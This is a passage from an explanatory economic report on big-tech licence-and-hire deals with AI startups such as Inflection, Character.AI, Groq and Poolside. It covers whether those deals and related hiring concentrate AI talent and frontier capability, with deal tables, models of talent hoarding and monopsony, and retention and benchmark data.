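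In some of its deals, Nvidia has also invested in the remaining company. The investment helps the startup look for a new business and gives Nvidia a share of any success. Nvidia agreed to invest $1 billion in the coding startup Poolside at a valuation of $12 billion before the new money. That would give Nvidia about 7.7 percent of a company worth $13 billion after the investment.

### Seven deals and their aftermath

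| Deal | Price | Who moved | What the buyer got | The remaining company afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–Inflection, March 2024 | About $650 million | Two founders, nearly all staff | Licence to AI models | Turned to business customers |
| Amazon–Adept, June 2024 | Not public | Founders, two-thirds of staff | Licence to technology | Kept working on AI agents, with a much smaller team |
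| Google–Character.AI, August 2024 | About $2.7 billion | Both founders, 30 researchers | Licence to AI models | Kept its chatbot service, stopped building its own models |
| Meta–Scale AI, June 2025 | $14.3 billion | Chief executive, some staff | 49 percent stake | Kept selling training data, but lost major customers |
| Google–Windsurf, July 2025 | About $2.4 billion | Chief executive, a co-founder, some researchers | Licence to coding technology | Sold to another startup within days |
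| Nvidia–Groq, December 2025 | $17 billion or $20 billion | Founder, president, most staff | Licence to chip technology | Runs a cloud service; worth $3.5 billion in August 2026 |
| Nvidia–Poolside, August 2026 | $6 billion, plus $1 billion invested | Offers to 109 staff | Licence to model-building software; a stake | Founders stayed; new plan undisclosed |

Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, both formerly of DeepMind, founded Inflection in 2022 with the investor Reid Hoffman. The company built an assistant called Pi on models it trained itself. Investors, including Microsoft, had put in more than $1 billion at a valuation of $4 billion. Microsoft then hired Suleyman, Simonyan and nearly all of Inflection's other staff to form a new unit, Microsoft AI. Britain's competition authority later reviewed and cleared the deal. Kazimirov puts the licence fee at $620 million. Press reports gave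 a total of about $650 million, with the rest reportedly paid for Inflection's promise not to sue over the hiring. Inflection kept its technology but had to find a new team and a new business.

According to Kazimirov, Inflection's investors got back about 1.1 to 1.5 times what they put in and kept their shares. The fee alone could not have paid for this, since it was smaller than the amount Inflection had raised. Inflection may have used unspent cash, or the figure may cover only some investors.

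Adept wanted to build AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer for their users. It raised over $400 million and reached a valuation of about $1 billion, but never released a public product. Amazon hired its remaining founders and about two-thirds of its employees, and put its chief executive, David Luan, in charge of a new research laboratory. Most of the licence fee went to Adept's investors. The rest helped keep the company going, but Kazimirov expected Adept to need another company's models because its own had become obsolete.

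Character.AI lets people chat with invented characters. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, left Google after it declined to release a chatbot they had built there. Google's deal brought both back, along with 30 of the startup's roughly 130 employees, and Shazeer became a technical co-leader of Google's main AI models, Gemini. Investors received about $88 a share, roughly 2.5 times the price in the startup's 2023 funding round, and the remaining staff received a one-off payment for their shares. Character.AI kept its users but began building on open models such as Meta's Llama, which anyone can download and adapt.

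Meta's deal with Scale AI, which prepared data for training AI models, does not fit the licence-and-hire category neatly. Meta mainly bought a 49 percent non-voting stake, and Scale passed the money on to its shareholders. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to run Meta's AI work. Google and OpenAI, two of Meta's competitors, reportedly cut back their business with Scale after the deal, and Scale laid off about 14 percent of its staff a month later.

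Windsurf, which made an AI tool for programmers, had been negotiating a sale to OpenAI for about $3 billion. When those talks failed, Google licensed Windsurf's technology and hired its chief executive, Varun Mohan, with part of the research team. Windsurf's product survived only because Cognition, another maker of AI coding tools, bought the rest of the company a few days later. Many of the employees Google did not hire would reportedly have received little money from its deal, but Cognition promised all the remaining employees a share in the second one.

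Groq designs chips for inference, which means running a trained model to answer users' requests. In December 2025, Groq announced that its founder Jonathan Ross, its president and other staff would join Nvidia, and that a new chief executive would run the company and its cloud service, GroqCloud. The announcement did not include a price. Nvidia hired most of the staff, according to Yang's *英伟达拟斥资60亿美元获Poolside AI模型授权，另投10亿美元并吸纳百余名员工*.

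Many news reports put the price of Nvidia's deal with Groq at $20 billion. Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia's licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) gives $17 billion, which matches Nvidia's annual report. According to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026), Nvidia disclosed that it had paid $13 billion at closing and owed another $4 billion within a year. The higher figure may include pay promised to the staff who moved, since accountants generally treat pay for future work separately from the purchase price.

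In its accounts, Nvidia valued the technology at $2.5 billion and recorded $14.4 billion, about 85 percent of the total, as goodwill, which is the part of a price that a buyer can't assign to particular assets. Under US accounting rules, goodwill arises only when a company acquires something that counts as a business, and it includes the value of a team that already works together. So Nvidia's accountants treated the deal as the acquisition of a business, although merger law has its own tests. We can't tell from the goodwill figure why Nvidia paid so much. It could reflect the skill of Groq's engineers, the benefits of combining their work with Nvidia's, or the benefit of having one fewer competitor.

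Groq has done better than most of the remaining companies. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory*, reports that Groq raised $650 million after the deal and had closed a $350 million funding round at a valuation of $3.5 billion by August 2026. Nvidia took part in that round.

Poolside trained open-weight models for programming, which others could download and run. Nvidia licensed Poolside's Model Factory, software that automates training and testing new models. The terms come from a letter to Poolside's investors, which states that the deal is "not an acquisition and it is not an acquihire". Poolside plans to pay the whole $6 billion to its investors by the end of 2027.

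The three founders stayed and the engineers received the job offers, which reverses the usual arrangement. The AI newsletter Latent Space estimated that the 109 people were the overwhelming majority of Poolside's technical staff. Co-founder Eiso Kant had said the month before that fewer than 115 engineers and researchers had worked on Poolside's latest model. The 109 are to work on Nemotron, Nvidia's family of open-weight models, according to Gear Live's *Nvidia Just Paid $6 Billion for a Startup It Didn't Buy* (2026). In late August, Poolside still offered its existing models and coding tools but had reportedly stopped building frontier models, according to AI Engineer's *Poolside* (2026).

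In five of the seven deals, the remaining company kept some kind of business under its own name but either gave up the work that had made it a potential rival or lost most of the people it needed to do that work. The exceptions are Windsurf, whose product passed to a new owner, and Scale, which was never trying to build its own frontier models.

### Were the buyers trying to neutralise rivals?

Kazimirov doubts that buyers' internal documents will often reveal their motives, because large technology companies have taught employees to be careful about what they write. Kazimirov therefore looks for circumstantial signs that a buyer wanted to neutralise a rival, chiefly similar products at the two companies, a high purchase price and the disappearance of the startup's product.

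On this basis, Kazimirov considers Google's deal with Character.AI the most suspicious of the three, followed by Microsoft's and then Amazon's with Adept. Google already competed with Character.AI and paid a modest premium. Kazimirov argues that Amazon's deal looked more like a way into the market than the removal of a competitor, on the mistaken premise that Amazon had not released a large general-purpose model before it hired Adept's team. Amazon had been offering its own Titan models since 2023, but Titan was not a leading model and Adept had no public product, so the ranking still seems reasonable.

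Groq would probably come above all three. Nvidia dominates the market for AI chips, and Groq sold an alternative for one of their main uses. In the theory of killer acquisitions, the motive is strongest when a company has a very profitable product and few serious rivals. None of the other buyers had a comparable hold on the market for AI models. If Google had wanted to protect Gemini by removing competitors, Character.AI would have been an odd choice, since OpenAI and Anthropic were much bigger threats.

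Poolside and Nvidia both make open-weight models, so their products are close too. But Nvidia earns most of its money from chips, and companies that train models are its customers. Losing one of them could reduce demand for chips, so Nvidia had less reason to want to eliminate Poolside as a competitor than a company that depended on selling models would have had. Scale was a supplier to Meta, and the concern there is that Meta's rivals had shared their training-data plans with a company in which Meta now owned almost half the shares.

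The price of a deal is hard to interpret. A high price can be a warning sign, because a company that fears a rival will pay more to remove it. Inflection's investors got back little more than they put in. Character.AI's received 2.5 times the 2023 share price, which Kazimirov considers well short of an outsized return, such as ten times the original investment. Even at the lower figure of $17 billion, Nvidia paid about 2.5 times Groq's valuation of $6.9 billion from three months earlier.

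Poolside's investors did far better. The startup had raised about $626 million, according to the company database Sacra, so the $6 billion fee is between nine and ten times as much. The investors also keep their shares in a company that Nvidia valued at $12 billion, which the news site Forkast points out is four times its previous valuation. Yang reports that the $12 billion doesn't include the licence fee. Such a high valuation is hard to explain after Poolside lost most of its engineers, unless Nvidia has great faith in the undisclosed plan or the investment was partly another way to pay for the deal.

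But a buyer may pay a high price without wanting to remove a rival, because skilled AI researchers are scarce and it may have to outbid other companies for them. A buyer that does want to remove a rival may still pay a low price, because a startup in a weak position may have to accept little more than its stand-alone value. Inflection's low price could mean that Microsoft saw no threat, or that Inflection had few other options.

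Kazimirov thinks a product's disappearance is a clearer sign that the buyer wanted to remove a rival. Character.AI, Inflection and Adept all gave up trying to match OpenAI's models after their deals. As with the older acquisitions, though, this could have happened without that motive, since a startup can't train a competitive model without researchers or money. It would be stronger evidence if the buyers had stopped the teams from continuing their work, for instance by moving them to unrelated projects, but they mostly put them to work on AI models again.

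Groq shows the opposite problem. GroqCloud still operates, and The Energy Mag reports that Nvidia made the deal to introduce a product with both companies' names on it, so the technology has not been shelved. But customers who wanted an alternative to Nvidia's chips may be worse off if Groq can't design competitive new ones without its founder and most of its engineers. Someone who checks only whether a product still exists could miss this kind of harm for years.

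Kazimirov also asks whether the buyers' gains could make up for the loss of the startups, and suggests that the hired engineers helped Microsoft, Amazon and Google release new models in December 2024. The timing makes this doubtful for at least two of the three. Amazon announced its Nova models six days before it announced the laboratory led by Adept's former chief executive. Phi-4, the small Microsoft model that Kazimirov mentions, belonged to a series that began in 2023, before the Inflection deal. The claim is more plausible for Google, since Shazeer was helping to lead Gemini, but Gemini had many other engineers and would have had a new version anyway.

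Kazimirov accepts that the signs are ambiguous in each case and proposes that authorities compare similar deals, then pursue those that look most harmful. The comparison would help them decide which buyers' documents to request, but it couldn't establish the motive for a single deal. A pattern of deals could also have an innocent explanation, since large companies would have hired a series of teams if they all needed AI researchers when many startups were running short of money.

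### Could the startups have carried on alone?

The main defence of these deals is that they removed little competition, because the startups could no longer afford to train frontier models. Character.AI said the cost had become too high. Kazimirov thinks it plausible that Inflection's founders also realised they were falling behind. If so, the startups would probably have stopped competing anyway, and the deals at least let the engineers keep working with enough computing power.

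Poolside gave the most detailed account of this problem. In 2025 it sought to raise $2 billion. The American Bazaar reported that investors had committed more than $1 billion, and that Nvidia would put in $500 million, rising to $1 billion if Poolside met its fundraising targets. Poolside needed the money for a cluster of 40,000 Nvidia GB300 chips that was due to become available in January 2026. In the letter that Latent Space quotes, the founders said they had six weeks to raise the money, did not close the round in time and lost the cluster.

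The founders also thought one good model would not be enough. They believed 10,000 to 20,000 GB300s would let them rival current frontier models, but that matching the next year's would take a cluster far more than ten times as large. At the $50,000 per chip implied by the lost cluster ($2 billion divided by 40,000), ten times as many chips would cost $5 billion to $10 billion, and Poolside expected to need far more than that. Data centre space and computing power to rent were also in short supply.

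This is good evidence that Poolside couldn't stay at the frontier on its own. But the founders wanted the investors who received the letter to support the deal, so we should expect it to make the alternatives look bad. Poolside also doesn't seem to have been close to collapse. Kant had said a month earlier that it was hiring for every kind of research and engineering role. In July, its new model Laguna S outperformed an open-weight model nearly ten times its size from the startup Thinking Machines, according to Latent Space's *Inside the Model Factory*. Poolside might therefore have survived by making smaller, cheaper models, even if it never caught up with OpenAI.

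A startup that cannot train frontier models can still be a useful competitor. It can offer a cheaper product and test a different approach, and it might catch up later if training becomes cheaper. Kazimirov mentions the view that adapting open models may prove more efficient than training new ones. If that is right, companies like Character.AI could compete well without their own models, and it would matter less that they had stopped building them. The argument that training costs forced them to sell would also be weaker.

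Another problem arises when the buyer controls what the startup has run out of. Nvidia makes the chips that Poolside couldn't afford and was one of the main investors in the funding round that failed. It later spent $7 billion on the licence and the stake, enough to buy 140,000 chips at $50,000 each, although Poolside would still have needed somewhere to put them. Nvidia had no obligation to finance Poolside, and there is no evidence that it caused the round to fail. But a startup's failure to raise enough money from others is weaker evidence about its prospects when its supplier would rather hire its engineers than fund them. Microsoft, Amazon and Google are in a similar position because they sell the cloud computing that model developers need.

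The defence is much more convincing for some deals than for others. It is strongest for Adept, which had spent more than two years on a product it never released. It is plausible for Character.AI and Inflection, although Inflection had raised a large sum the year before and released a new model less than two weeks before its deal. For Poolside, it explains why the company left the frontier race, but not why nearly all of its engineers had to go to one buyer.

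The defence hardly applies to the other three. Investors valued Groq at $6.9 billion a few months before its deal, and it has raised more money since. OpenAI was willing to pay about $3 billion for Windsurf, so the realistic alternative to Google's deal was probably a sale to another large AI company. Scale had substantial revenue, and its customers included some of the largest AI developers.

Even when a startup was going to give up, the deal affected where its people went. If Poolside had closed its model-building business, some of its engineers would probably have joined Nvidia, but others would have gone to different companies or founded new ones. The deal gave most of them a reason to go to the same employer.

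## Do these deals concentrate talent?

When a large company takes on a startup's team, it has often outbid someone else. The highest bidder isn't always the company that can make the best use of the team, because a company may also pay to keep a team away from a rival.

### Hiring a team to keep it from a rival

Suppose two competitors, A and B, want to hire the same team. The team would add 10 to A's profits but 14 to B's, because its skills suit B's products better. If B hired the team, A would also lose 8 to its stronger rival. A is therefore 18 better off hiring the team than letting B have it, so it will bid up to 18. If B would lose nothing when A hired the team, it will bid only up to 14. A can then win by paying slightly more than 14, even though the team would be more productive at B. A loses about 4 on the deal, but it would have lost 8 if B had won.

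In practice, B would probably lose something too if A got the team. If B stood to lose more than 4, its limit would rise above 18 and it would outbid A. So A wins only if the two companies' combined profits are higher with the team at A than at B. Benkert, Letina and Liu analyse this kind of bidding in *Startup Acquisitions*. They think this condition is unlikely to hold when competitors sell identical products, but could hold when each has many loyal customers.

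In their main model, the companies take turns instead. Two equally strong companies compete in one market, and the startup operates in a separate one, so neither company has a product to protect from it. Each company is either a good or a poor match for the team, and only that company knows which. The first company to discover the startup can make an offer. If it makes none, or the startup refuses, the second company can make an offer. A company that is a good match always buys. The second company doesn't buy if it is a poor match, since there is nobody left to keep the team from.

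The first company may buy even if it is a poor match. Suppose A moves first in the example, and the startup would earn 12 on its own. A has to pay 12 for a team that adds only 10, so it loses 2. If it doesn't buy, there is a probability *λ* that B is a good match and hires the team, which would cost A 8. A therefore buys if

8*λ* ≥ 12 − 10

or whenever *λ* is at least 25 percent. In general, the condition is

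*λ* ≥ (*π* − *g*) / *ℓ*

where *π* is what the startup would earn on its own, *g* is what the team adds to the profits of a poorly matched buyer, and *ℓ* is what that buyer would lose if a well-matched rival hired the team.

Benkert, Letina and Liu call this talent hoarding, even if the hired team is working, because the team would be more productive elsewhere. At the 25 percent threshold, there is a three-in-four chance that the startup would have stayed independent rather than been bought by B. The deal is wasteful even though the startup didn't compete with either company, so a competition authority can't assume that an acqui-hire is harmless just because the products don't overlap.

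Acquirers are more likely to hoard people than technology. If another company could make better use of the startup's software, the acquirer could sell or license it to that company and both would gain. The acquirer doesn't own its employees, so it can't sell or license them and can only try to stop them from leaving.

In the model, a dominant company has more reason to hoard because it has more to lose from a stronger challenger. The motive mostly disappears when there are many competitors, because one rival's gain then harms each of the others very little. It is also weaker when the startup can bargain for a high price, or when all the bidders already know about the startup. Most of the AI startups in the recent licence-and-hire deals were well known, and several rich companies were looking for researchers, so the main model probably overestimates the problem in those deals. Nvidia's deal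 with Groq fits the model better than most because Nvidia dominates AI chips.

A minority stake can serve the same purpose more cheaply if it lets the investor block a sale to a rival. *Startup Acquisitions* predicts that companies would make such investments more often than wasteful acqui-hires, but that each investment would do less damage because the startup keeps operating.

Banning acqui-hires wouldn't necessarily help consumers. If few companies are a good match for a startup's employees, a poorly matched company has little reason to fear that a rival would benefit from hiring them, so it doesn't buy, and the few deals that happen are useful. Most deals are also useful if good matches are common. A ban is most likely to help between these extremes, but an authority would struggle to tell which situation it was in.

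### Buying the other employer

A company that only wants a startup's staff could offer them jobs without buying the startup. In *Acquihiring for Monopsony Power*, Bar-Isaac, Johnson and Nocke (2024) explain that it might pay the startup's shareholders as well because buying the startup removes a competitor for the same workers. This can add to the company's monopsony power, which is the power of an employer with few competitors to keep wages low.

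Suppose a researcher would produce 10 at a startup and 11 at a large company. The researcher believes in the startup's mission and values working there as much as 3 in extra pay. Neither employer can offer a wage below 4. If the large company tries to hire the researcher directly, it can offer at most 11, while the startup can offer up to 10, which is worth 13 to the researcher. The researcher stays at the startup for a wage of 8 and a total benefit of 11, including the 3 from the mission.

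Now suppose the large company offers to buy the startup first. Without a bidding war, the startup would have paid the researcher 4 and kept a profit of 6, so its shareholders accept 6. The company then hires the researcher at the minimum wage of 4, spending 10 in total to gain 11. The researcher gets 4, compared with 11 if the two employers had competed, or 7 (a wage of 4 plus the benefit of 3) if the large company had never appeared. The deal also reduces total value, because the researcher's work was worth 13 at the startup, including the personal benefit, but only 11 at the large company.

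The argument also holds without the personal benefit. In a more general version of the model, the buyer can threaten to poach the staff if the startup refuses to sell. The threat lowers the startup's price, so the buyer may profit even from moving people to jobs where they produce less.

This probably doesn't describe the best-known AI researchers, because the model assumes that only a few employers can make full use of a worker. Bar-Isaac and colleagues expect competition from other buyers to make acqui-hiring less attractive. A founder with enough shares to veto a sale can also refuse a bad deal. The argument applies better to employees with few shares and no say in the sale, especially if their skills are useful to only one or two large companies. Big tech companies have also tried to limit competition for staff before. Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe once agreed not to poach each other's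 employees, and had to pay $415 million when the agreements came to light.

### Do the acquired employees stay?

A deal can concentrate talent for long only if the people stay. In *Organizational Mismatch*, Kim (2020) used US Census employment records to follow 230,000 people whose startups were bought between 1990 and 2011. The study compared them with the same buyers' ordinary hires from the same year, matched by earnings, age and sex. In the first year after the acquisition, 34 percent of the acquired workers left, compared with 12 percent of the ordinary hires. The gap narrowed in later years.

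Kim's explanation is that ordinary hires choose their employer, whereas most acquired workers have no say in who buys their company. To test this, Kim measured how "entrepreneurial" each company was by how often its former employees had gone on to join startups. Acquired workers were more likely to leave if their old company was more entrepreneurial than the buyer, but a similar mismatch had little effect on whether ordinary hires left. High earners also left at higher rates, so buyers were probably losing some of the people they most wanted. The records don't show whether workers resigned or were dismissed. However, Kim excluded people who left almost immediately, and the acquired workers who left were not much more likely than other leavers to become unemployed.

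We shouldn't expect a third of the staff in a licence-and-hire deal to leave within a year. Kim's main results exclude founders and the earliest employees, who are often the people a licence-and-hire buyer wants most. These deals also involve individual job offers, which people can turn down, and the team often moves with its founders. A later version of the study, *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy* (Kim, 2024), found that the gap in departure rates between acquired and ordinary workers was smaller when the founding team stayed together, when people had worked at the startup for longer, or when the buyer kept the startup separate.

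But even a very expensive deal may not keep its most important recruit for long. Noam Shazeer returned to Google in the $2.7 billion Character.AI deal in August 2024 and left for OpenAI in June 2026 (Quartz, 2026).

Newer data on AI companies mostly cover ordinary employees. The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 how many of the people AI companies had hired in the previous two years still worked there, according to Fortune (2025). *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from Zeki Data, a British data company, on how many researchers and advanced engineers each company hires for every one who leaves.

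| Company | Recent hires still there (2025) | Hires per departure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) |

The ratio in the last column depends on how fast a company is growing as well as on how many people leave. Anthropic's ratio would fall if it hired fewer people, even if its staff were no keener to leave. Still, DeepMind's ratio was about 12 in the second quarter of 2023, so its position has worsened considerably.

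### Do departures spread talent again?

Some people who leave large companies start new laboratories. In August 2026, Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean and three colleagues left to found Discovery Loop. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, had left earlier that year to found Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou left DeepMind in 2024 to found Reflection AI. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, told Nolan that research-minded staff were leaving in unusually large numbers to set up companies and were "bringing some of their friends with them".

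Acquisitions themselves may contribute to this. Another study of the same period, *Startup Acquisitions, Relocation, and Employee Entrepreneurship* (Kim, 2022), found that being acquired made a startup's employees substantially more likely to found new companies. One possible reason is that the new owner doesn't prioritize their ideas. If so, the new companies may be trying approaches that large companies turned down, which would increase variety.

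But most of the researchers who leave DeepMind go to other large employers. According to Zeki, 60 percent of those who left in the year to August 2026 went to three companies, with 25 percent going to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. This has weakened Google's position, especially in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, where DeepMind's share of research and advanced-engineering hires fell from 49 percent in 2022–23 to 18.6 percent in 2025–26. Anthropic and Mistral, a French developer, gained the most there. So talent has spread from one leading company to several, and much less to everyone else.

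People who leave big tech to start new laboratories can also end up back there, as happened with Inflection and Character.AI. Whether today's departures spread talent for long depends partly on how many of the new companies can stay independent. Discovery Loop and Ineffable Intelligence are too new to provide much evidence.

### The case that the harm is limited

Caminade, Kirk Fair and colleagues (2025), in *Acquihires in the Technology Sector*, review the research on both acqui-hires and licence-and-hire deals. They work for Analysis Group, an economic consultancy, though they write that the opinions are their own and not those of the firm or its clients. They consider four concerns:

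- The deals may be killer acquisitions in disguise.
- They may make people less willing to invest in startups.
- They may lead to talent hoarding.
- They may give buyers power over wages.

The paper notes that shareholders' payouts from licence-and-hire deals vary. Investors in Inflection, Character.AI and Scale did well, according to research it cites by Broughman, Wansley and Weinstein. But investors in Prompt AI, whose team Apple hired in 2025, reportedly didn't get all their money back. These deals may therefore encourage investment less than ordinary purchases do.

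Caminade and colleagues also describe several factors that could reduce the harm. One is that employees, unlike patents or factories, can leave and take their knowledge to other companies, although this doesn't bring back the startup. The evidence on retention supports this, and they cite research by Ng and Stuart showing that the most senior and highly educated acquired employees are especially likely to leave. Non-compete clauses could still hold people back. Portugal's competition authority found them in some AI developers' employment contracts, but the European Commission reported that they were not widespread in the industry.

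Caminade and colleagues also doubt that hoarding is common in AI. They think buyers of AI startups are unlikely to be poor matches for the teams, because the pressure to innovate is so strong. This is a good reason to doubt that buyers pay researchers to do nothing. It is less convincing against the milder kind of hoarding in the model, in which the team does useful work but would do better work elsewhere.

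Another argument is that the buyer could have hired the same people individually. If so, blocking a deal might not stop the buyer from getting the team, but the concentration could still be harmful. Caminade and colleagues themselves note that hiring people one at a time is an imperfect substitute for hiring a whole team.

Finally, they argue that the startup may stay independent, or that the buyer may fail to integrate the team. They cite Scale, which promised to keep operating separately from Meta. But Scale lost major customers after the deal, and most of the companies left behind by licence-and-hire deals gave up the work that had made them potential rivals. Failed integration would make the buyer less powerful, but it would also remove the main benefit of the deal, since neither company would have a working team.

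### Deals compared with ordinary recruitment

Large companies were attracting a growing share of AI researchers long before the first licence-and-hire deals. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) followed 42,000 AI researchers in the United States over two decades and found that they increasingly moved to large, established companies as the pay gap between industry and universities widened. According to the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, which published the study, pay for the top 1 percent in industry more than tripled after 2001, from $595,000 to $1.94 million a year in 2015 dollars. The best-paid academics' salaries grew by only about 30 percent, to $392,000.

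*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng et al., 2026) measured how AI workers moved between companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia. In 2010, the tenth of companies that hired the most AI workers from other firms made 55.8 percent of those hires. By 2022, the top tenth made 73 percent. The equivalent share for other workers was higher, at about 83 percent, but hardly changed.

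Past hiring also seemed to help companies attract more AI workers. In the US estimates, a company that had hired twice as many AI workers as another could expect to hire slightly more than twice as many new ones. But the leading companies changed fairly quickly. On average, 72.6 percent of the most central US companies in the AI network kept that status from one year to the next, compared with 90.5 percent in the network for other workers.

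The study is a poor guide to frontier AI, however. It ends in 2022, before the licence-and-hire deals and most of the recent rise in pay. It identifies AI workers by keywords in their job titles and descriptions, so it counts a data scientist at a supermarket chain as well as someone who trains frontier models. JPMorgan Chase, Walmart and General Motors were among the ten most central companies in the US network. The US network alone included 2,255 companies, so the top tenth is a much larger group than big tech. The study also counts only moves between companies with different parents, so it could miss people who join through an acquisition if the database records their startup as part of the buyer.

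Zeki's data are more recent and cover more relevant jobs. They include 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering roles at ten companies, as of August 2026. But they leave out managers and executives, many of whom are leading researchers, and anyone without a public profile. Because they cover only ten companies, they can't show what share of all AI researchers work there. A survey by Japan's Fair Trade Commission, which Caminade and colleagues cite, found that AI talent was not concentrated in a few companies. There could still be a shortage at the frontier, since many people can use or adapt AI models but far fewer have trained one of the largest.

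We would most like to know how many people with experience of training frontier models work at each company, and how many of them arrived through a deal, but none of these measures shows this. The available figures suggest that deals account for a small part of the total. The 109 people in Nvidia's deal with Poolside would make up about 0.5 percent of Zeki's 20,900. Zeki also found that OpenAI's research and engineering workforce had grown by about 97 percent a year since 2022, and Anthropic's by 152 percent. Most of that growth probably came from ordinary recruitment, since the startups in these deals tend to be small.

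In the summer of 2025, Meta hired Alexandr Wang through the Scale deal and also offered researchers at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic packages worth up to hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. A company with that much money can build a strong team without buying a startup.

Startups can also lose important staff without a deal. In January 2026, several people left Thinking Machines, a laboratory founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati. A former OpenAI researcher in touch with its employees told Fortune (2026) that the departures had more to do with money than anything else. Google and Meta have offered shares that employees can sell within months, while shares in a young startup may never be worth anything. Even if a merger authority had blocked the licence-and-hire deals, the buyers could have used the same offers to hire at least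 some of the people they wanted.

These deals may still concentrate talent more than hiring the same number of people individually would. When a company recruits individuals, the startup can try to keep them or hire replacements, and other employers can make competing offers. In a licence-and-hire deal, the payout gives investors little reason to resist, and most of the team can leave at once. The startup then has little left to attract new researchers, so the market loses an employer as well as a team. This matters most for the few startups whose staff have trained competitive models, because there are few other places to learn how.

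## How concentrated is frontier capability, and how much of that is due to acquisitions?

Anthropic and OpenAI had the strongest AI models in late 2026, and neither belongs to a big tech company. Both grew mainly by raising money and recruiting, not by buying startups. But big tech companies own more than a quarter of Anthropic, Microsoft held a similar share of OpenAI in October 2025, and both developers rent much of their computing power from their investors. So frontier capability looks more concentrated if we count the companies that fund and supply the developers instead of the developers themselves.

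### Who has the best models?

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests for AI models, into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, beating the previous high of 169 by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a five-point lead equals about four months of progress.

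Leads of this size don't last long. Google took the record from OpenAI at the end of March 2025 and lost it 16 days later. The margins were also small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. OpenAI's winning score of 147.1 was within the range that Epoch AI considered plausible for Google's model.

The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes a similar measure, the Intelligence Index. The scores below are from October and November 2026.

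| Developer | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | First place |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 |
| Moonshot AI (China) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 |
| Meta | Muse Wonder | 44 |
| DeepSeek (China) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32 |
| Z.ai (China) | GLM-5.3 | 32 |

The top three places come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and Meta's score from its *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). Google is close behind the two leaders, but there is a large gap after that. Meta is 16 points behind Google, well over a year after its Scale AI deal and hiring spree. That spending did not put Meta at the frontier, though the company might have been even further behind without it.

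The order also depends on the tests used. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, biology and finance, but thought it was bad at software engineering. In the October version of the Intelligence Index (Artificial Analysis, 2026), Anthropic's models came first on four of the nine tests, OpenAI's on two, and Google's, Meta's and Moonshot's on one each. A company can therefore be well behind overall and still be the best at something customers want.

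Open-weight models are further behind. Most of the leading ones come from China. In October the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the leader by 12 points, and its weights weren't yet available. The best models that people could download were 26 points behind the leader and scored lower than Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models.

These gaps also depend on which tests are used. In the previous version of the index, the best open-weight model was only 3 points behind. For the new version, Artificial Analysis replaced or upgraded five of the tests, and 60 percent of the index now relies on private questions or answers. Models can do well on public tests partly because the questions are in their training data, so the larger gap may be more accurate. The gap may also be larger simply because the new tests are better at separating the strongest models.

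Even so, a model doesn't have to be at the frontier to be dangerous. Software companies often publish a security fix before it reaches users, and an attacker can study the fix to work out the flaw. Epoch's researchers gave GLM-5.3 this task in an offline test, and Bogaart and colleagues report that it built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox without human input, for about $1,000 each. Such attacks used to require a lot of time and expertise, or special access to a frontier model. Concentrating the best models in a few companies may therefore give those companies a head start on new risks, but it doesn't keep dangerous capabilities exclusive to them for long.

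### How economists measure concentration

Competition authorities often use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of all the companies' percentage market shares. Suppose five companies have shares of 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 percent. The index is

30² + 25² + 20² + 15² + 10² = 2,250

If the two smallest companies merge, their combined share is 25 percent, and the index becomes

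30² + 25² + 20² + 25² = 2,550

The increase of 300 is twice the product of the two companies' shares, 2 × 15 × 10. The same formula works for any merger, because (*a* + *b*)² is larger than *a*² + *b*² by 2*ab*. Under the US agencies' 2023 merger guidelines, a merger is presumptively illegal if it raises the index by more than 100 points, to a level above 1,800, as this one would.

If the largest company buys a startup with no sales, the increase is 2 × 30 × 0, or zero, however promising the startup's technology is.

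Comparing the index before and after the deal misses the loss because it leaves out what would have happened without the deal. If the startup had stayed independent, it might have won 2 percentage points from each of the five companies. The shares would then have been 28, 23, 18, 13, 8 and 10 percent, and the index would have fallen to 1,970. With the purchase, the index stays at 2,250, which is 280 points higher than in that scenario. That difference is almost as large as the increase from merging the two smallest of the five companies.

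An authority could try to estimate the startup's future market share, but the estimate would depend heavily on a guess about whether it would succeed. Most startups in the licence-and-hire deals had no sales, or small sales compared with their buyers, so the index would have flagged few of those deals.

It is also unclear which shares to use for AI. Shares of consumer chatbot use, sales to businesses and computing power could each give a different index. Benchmark scores can't substitute for market shares, because a developer with the best model may have fewer customers than one with a cheaper model that is good enough. The standard index also treats two companies as separate even if one owns a large part of the other, which is a serious limitation in this industry.

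### When big tech owns part of a competitor

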